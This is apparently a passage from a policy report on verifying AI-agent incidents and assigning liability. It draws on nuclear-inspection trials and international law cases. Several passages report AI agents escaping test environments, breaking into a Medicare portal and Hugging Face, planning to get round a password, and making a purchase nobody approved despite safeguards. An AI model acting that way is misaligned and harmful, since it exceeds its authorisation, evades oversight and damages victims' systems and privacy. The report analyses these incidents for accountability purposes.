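A trial inspection could measure both what investigators find and which secrets they learn. The organisers would stage an incident in which an agent copied, say, 12 invented patient records, hid some in a compressed file and falsified a log entry. They would also plant a few false trade secrets in the transcripts. Separate teams would investigate using different methods, while the host team tried to mislead them. The organisers could then count the facts about the incident that each team found, the mistakes it made, the hours it took and the false secrets it learned.

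Trials also reveal practical problems that are easy to miss in planning. In the 2009 exercise, inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, which gave some of them a chance to take measurements unsupervised. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that events could easily disrupt participants' confidence in the process during a British-American exercise in 2010 and 2011.

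Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for measured results. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, from a partnership of countries with and without nuclear weapons, reports that participants thought existing ideas should make international monitoring of warhead dismantlement possible. They may be right, but a walkthrough cannot show how often inspectors would detect cheating. In 2009 the host and inspector teams were both highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what they called "obvious weaknesses" in the technology, procedures and security. The two teams had also become friendlier during the work, and Norway and the United Kingdom later warned that people can mistake trust in the other side for confidence in the process.

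Governments could run a trial without a treaty or access to a leading developer's secrets. The national AI safety institutes could use a model whose weights are already public and a mock hospital with invented patients, just as the nuclear exercise used cobalt instead of plutonium.

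## Does a verified finding lead to responsibility and compensation?

Suppose inspectors can prove that the developer's agent copied the hospital's files, but nobody has agreed to pay for the damage. State C can bring a claim against state A, the hospital can sue the developer, or both can look for a fund that pays without a lawsuit. Each route requires different proof.

### When a state answers for a private company

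A state is not answerable for everything that happens on its territory. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules in 2001. A state owes compensation if it breaches an international obligation through conduct that is attributable to it. The conduct of its officials and armed forces is attributable. A private company's conduct normally is not, unless:

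- the company was using governmental powers that the law had given it
- the company was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control
- the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has interpreted "control" narrowly. In 1986 it held that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make every Contra abuse an American act. A subsidy or a government contract would therefore not make state A answerable for the agent, although an order from its intelligence service would. Nobody has alleged anything of this kind in the Medicare case. Albanese said there was "no suggestion of foreign actors", according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*

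State C would therefore have to claim that state A itself failed to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to stop people on its territory from harming other states. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, although it did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. State C would have to show that state A knew or should have known about the danger, could have acted and did not.

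It would be hard to show that the American government knew about the danger before the Medicare break-in, which happened almost a month before Hugging Face disclosed its attack. A claim over a later incident would be easier to prove, because the government now knows that agents can escape from tests. Formal notice would also strengthen a claim. If state C sent its evidence to state A on the first morning, and state A did nothing while the agent entered two more hospitals, the claim for those two would be much stronger than for the first.

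Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it is. The United States and Britain have said they do not see enough state practice to establish such a rule. People harmed by an American developer's AI agent would therefore be relying on a duty that the US government does not accept.

### Trail Smelter and the proof of damage

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal decide what it owed for later years. The United States claimed about $2 million more. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage to farmland and timber. It awarded nothing for livestock or for property in the nearest town, because the United States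 had not proved the damage, and it rejected the claim for local businesses' losses as too remote.

In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, where the consequences are serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. But it accepted a reasonable estimate of the amount of damage where an exact figure was impossible. Under this approach, the hospital would need firm proof that the agent had caused damage but could estimate the cost. The Medicare break-in, which the agency rated "low" in impact, would probably not be serious enough.

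After its scientific advisers had studied the smelter through several growing seasons, the tribunal also required the smelter to measure wind and sulphur dioxide continuously and to limit its emissions according to the weather. A similar order could require an AI developer to keep logs and show periodically that its repair still works. But the tribunal could impose the smelter's requirements only because both governments had given it that power in the treaty.

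The United States had also asked for the cost of its investigations. The tribunal refused, but it allowed up to $7,500 a year for future investigations that found damage. The investigation may be the largest cost of an agent incident, so an AI treaty should specify who pays for it.

### Corfu Channel and evidence that another state holds

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ held in 1949 that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But a state with exclusive control over its territory may hold all the direct proof, so the court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

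The inference still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. The court sent naval experts to the coast, and they concluded that Albania's lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. It ordered Albania to pay £843,947, but Albania did not pay, and the two countries settled only in 1992.

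This reasoning fits a foreign developer's transcripts in one respect, since the victim cannot obtain them. But the court could infer what Albania's government knew because Albania's own lookouts were watching the channel. A transcript sits on a company's computers, and the home state may never have seen it. It would show what the developer could have known, which is not enough for a claim against the state. The argument is stronger if the home state has the legal power to obtain the transcript but refuses to do so. Even then, a court might infer from the refusal that the agent did what the hospital's log suggests, but it could hardly infer that the agent read a particular patient's file.

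The court also ruled against Britain for collecting evidence in Albanian waters. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court rejected this justification and found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. A state that hacked into a developer's servers abroad to copy a transcript could expect a similar ruling. An affected state could also have trouble getting a hearing, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given general consent.

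Inferences are more useful against the developer in a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. American federal courts can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion after 30 days, before anyone knew about the incident, would not meet that test, though deletion after the hospital had written to complain might.

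### Cosmos 954 and strict liability between states

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the state that launches an object is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. Canada therefore had to show that the debris came from a Soviet satellite and had caused damage, but not that the Soviet Union had been careless.

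The convention defines damage as harm to people or property, but the debris had not injured anyone or knocked down any structures. Canada argued that dangerous radioactive debris had made the land unfit for use, and that the cost of finding and removing it was therefore damage to property. A hospital could similarly argue that it cannot safely use a system an intruder has entered until someone has checked it.

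Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only costs it would not have had without the accident. Most of the rest went on costs such as the pay of soldiers who would have been on duty anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, without accepting that the convention required it to. Canada recovered about half of its claim and a little over a fifth of what it had spent.

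Space law also covers private companies, because a state is liable for objects launched from its territory even if a company owns them. If a treaty made home states liable for AI agents in the same way, state C could claim compensation without showing what state A had known, and state A would have a financial reason to supervise its developers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict liability for satellites when governments did most of the launching, but the United States has much less reason to accept it now for private AI companies whose agents run millions of tasks.

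### Where the hospital can sue

A private claim avoids the question of attribution to a state, but it can raise the questions of which country's courts could hear it and whose law they would apply. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead.

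Suppose state C is an EU member and the developer is Californian. EU rules on jurisdiction mostly cover defendants based in the EU, so the courts in the hospital's country would decide under national law whether they could hear a case against the developer. Many countries allow such a case if the damage happened on their territory. The hospital might win easily, especially if the developer didn't appear in court, but it would then have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment against the developer's assets. No treaty obliges the American court to do so. US state law usually allows courts to enforce foreign awards of damages if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction, but not foreign fines.

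If the hospital sued in California, the court would almost certainly have jurisdiction, and the hospital could use American disclosure rules to demand the transcript. But its legal costs would be high, and the judge might send the case back to state C as the more convenient place for a trial.

Section 1782, a US federal law, allows district courts to order a company in their district to produce evidence for a foreign case, including one the claimant is still preparing. The hospital could sue at home and ask a court in San Francisco for the transcript. The court may refuse or narrow the request, but unlike police seeking mutual legal assistance, the hospital would not have to show that anyone had committed a crime.

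### Which law applies

Courts in every EU state except Denmark use the Rome II Regulation to decide which law governs a claim for damage that doesn't arise from a contract. Under Article 4, they normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the act that caused it took place or where its indirect consequences are felt. The hospital could therefore normally rely on its own country's law. If it kept its patient files with a cloud firm in another country, the developer could argue that the damage occurred there. The court can also apply another country's law if the case is clearly much more closely connected with that country.

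Rome II does not cover violations of privacy, so patients whose files the agent copied would have to rely on national rules or EU data protection law. One break-in could therefore lead to claims under several laws.

### Fault and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Most of the evidence is in the developer's test results, safeguards and internal messages. Wijk and colleagues worked under terms that excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so even their detailed report would not prove negligence.

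Careful developers can also cause harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent unapproved purchases. Under a negligence rule, a developer might owe nothing for such an error. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, and the hospital would need to prove only whose agent was involved and what damage the agent had caused.

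Existing strict-liability rules for products leave large gaps. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside product liability. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital could not, and the directive would not cover an internal research model that never reached the market. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but the EU never adopted it.

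### Why computer-crime laws fit agents badly

Laws against hacking assume that a person acted knowingly. In Australia's Criminal Code, for example, the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend to cause access to restricted data and to know that the access is unauthorised. The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so an agent's written plan to get round a password cannot count as the required intent. The developer's engineers may have intended only to run a test or research medical spending.

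Where the offence allows it, prosecutors could instead try to prove recklessness, which usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a post on a personal blog, raises this possibility and says that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting the behaviour. A general prediction would not prove that managers knew about the risk in a particular test. Reports of earlier escapes from the same test environment would be far better evidence, which is another reason to preserve records of near misses.

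Australia's rapid review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age reports that it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to find someone who intended the break-in, but they would need evidence about the company's precautions, so investigators would have to examine safeguards as well as transcripts.

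### Claims and prosecutions so far

No victim or affected state is publicly known to have won compensation for the 2026 break-ins, and no prosecutor is known to have charged a developer over them. California's civil complaint against OpenAI is the main legal action that followed, but it was brought under state law and offers nothing to victims abroad.

Australian ministers at first left open the possibility of criminal proceedings. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the Medicare break-in raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a taskforce would consider this, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Several experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted (Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026)). In November, journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken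 no law, and he did not answer directly.

HeadTopics, which uses AI to help compile its reports, states that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. It is probably right about the consequences, but there isn't enough evidence to say that the agent broke no law, because the police never investigated and no court has considered the question. A new criminal offence would probably not cover conduct from June 2026, since criminal laws seldom apply retrospectively.

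According to the blog post on Hugging Face, the company reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The outcome of that report is not publicly known.

### Measuring the loss when nothing is destroyed

An intrusion costs a hospital money even when it leaves every file intact. The usual legal aim of compensation is to put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Compensation for an intrusion would therefore cover the hospital's extra costs and lost income, but not spending it would have made anyway or spending that leaves it better off than before.

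The table uses invented figures for a version of the hospital case in which the hospital switched off the appointment system for a day to check it, although the system had not crashed.

| Item | First estimate | Extra loss | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists, 400 hours at €150 | €60,000 | €60,000 | None |
| Hospital's own IT staff, 600 hours at €50 | €30,000 | €8,000 | Only the overtime was an extra cost |
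| 300 missed appointments at €80 | €24,000 | €8,000 | 200 patients came later |
| Letters to 10,000 patients at €1.50 | €15,000 | €15,000 | None |
| New security software | €50,000 | €0 | The hospital is now better protected than before |
| **Total** | **€179,000** | **€91,000** | |

The same questions would arise over the Medicare portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, analysts worked on the case overnight in a centre that operates around the clock, so their wages may not be an extra cost. Hiring outside penetration testers probably would be an extra cost. The agency also formed a team to fix coding flaws in its Medicare statistics services, but OpenAI could argue that these flaws needed fixing whether or not its agent found them.

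A developer could also argue that the victim was partly to blame. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, as Information Age reports. Many legal systems reduce damages when a victim's carelessness contributed to the loss.

The main American hacking law lets victims sue, and it counts the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage towards the $5,000 loss that most claims require. But the victim must show that someone intended the access. California's courts do not require the same intent to break in for a claim of interference with property, but in 2003 the state's Supreme Court rejected such a claim by the chip maker Intel over unwanted emails, because they had not damaged its computers or made them work less well. A claim over an agent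 that quietly reads files could fail for the same reason.

Lost privacy is harder to value and can cost far more. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes an earlier attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, which exposed the information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate compensation for a person who had only lost control of data taken from Facebook. At that rate, compensation for 10,000 copied patient records would total €1 million, more than ten times the hospital's own loss.

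But the patients would first have to prove that the agent had copied their records. In the earlier example, investigators could not rule out that it had copied up to 10,000 of 60,000 records. The chance that it had copied any one patient's records would be at most one in six, so no patient could show that this was more likely than not. All 60,000 patients could lose their cases even if 10,000 of them had suffered a loss.

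### Compensation funds and no-fault schemes

A fund can avoid this result because it does not have to follow the rules of a lawsuit. It could pay each of the 60,000 patients one-sixth of €100, or about €17. The total would still be about €1 million, and nobody would need to know which patients the agent had affected. The fund might overpay, since 10,000 is an upper limit, and some people would receive money for a loss they did not suffer.

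Tran looks at how other industries compensate people across borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine-sharing programme COVAX paid for serious injuries without requiring proof that a manufacturer was at fault. Claimants needed medical evidence of the injury and its link to the vaccine, but they did not have to sue a foreign company. They could apply even from countries with weak courts or ongoing wars. The table shows how such a scheme changes the evidence a victim of an AI agent would need.

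| Route | What the claimant must prove | What it need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence claim against the home state | The damage, where it came from, and what the government knew and failed to do | That the state was running the agent |
| Negligence claim against the developer | Whose agent it was, the damage and the developer's carelessness | That anyone intended the break-in |
| Strict-liability claim against the developer | Whose agent it was and the damage it caused | Carelessness |
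| Claim on a no-fault fund | That an AI agent caused the damage, and how much | Carelessness and, if the rules allow, whose agent it was |

The international fund for oil spills shows how payment can work without full attribution. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the fund, which can compensate victims even if nobody identifies the ship, provided the victims show that the oil came from a ship. An AI fund could likewise compensate a hospital that could not find the developer of the agent that harmed it. But oil from a tanker is easier to recognise than an AI agent's login, which may look exactly like a human hacker's. A fund that paid for every unexplained login would also end up covering ordinary hacking. It would need to require contributing developers to search their records whenever a claim arrives, and it would need some way to check their answers.

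To fund compensation, Tran suggests considering the layered system of nuclear insurance, in which private insurers pay first, a national pool pays next and governments jointly guarantee the rest. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 introduced this approach in the United States, with private cover of $50–65 million for each operator and a federal guarantee above it. Since 1975, reactor owners have also had to contribute after a serious accident at any plant. About 95 American reactors now share that risk, so a $1 billion bill would come to roughly $10.5 million per reactor. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord shared the same bill, each would owe about $167 million.

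Developers might accept that price for certainty, but a government guarantee is harder to defend. Tran points out that vaccines protect the public, whereas private companies develop AI mainly for profit. If taxpayers covered the losses while companies kept the profits, developers would have less reason to be careful. Tran finds that far more scholars favour no-fault compensation than favour full state funding for it, and makes an exception for projects in which the government is closely involved. The paper compares possible models without recommending a particular institution, so it leaves open who would run a fund and who could force developers to join.

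Haykel also considers offering developers immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their work. A court would then examine whether the developer had met those conditions before the break-in, rather than how the break-in happened. The hospital could prove everything about the incident and still receive nothing, unless a fund paid instead. According to HeadTopics, Australia plans a milder version that would give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. Investigators would then have to establish exactly when the company discovered the incident, which only the company's records would show.

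A fund would weaken deterrence less if it paid the victim first and then tried to recover the money from the developer. It might pay the hospital within weeks, based on the hospital's logs and invoices, while investigators spent months on the transcript. The fund would have more money and expertise to pursue the developer than a single hospital has, and careless developers would still pay for the damage. It could also charge higher contributions to developers with poor incident records, as long as it did not penalise developers for looking harder and reporting more.
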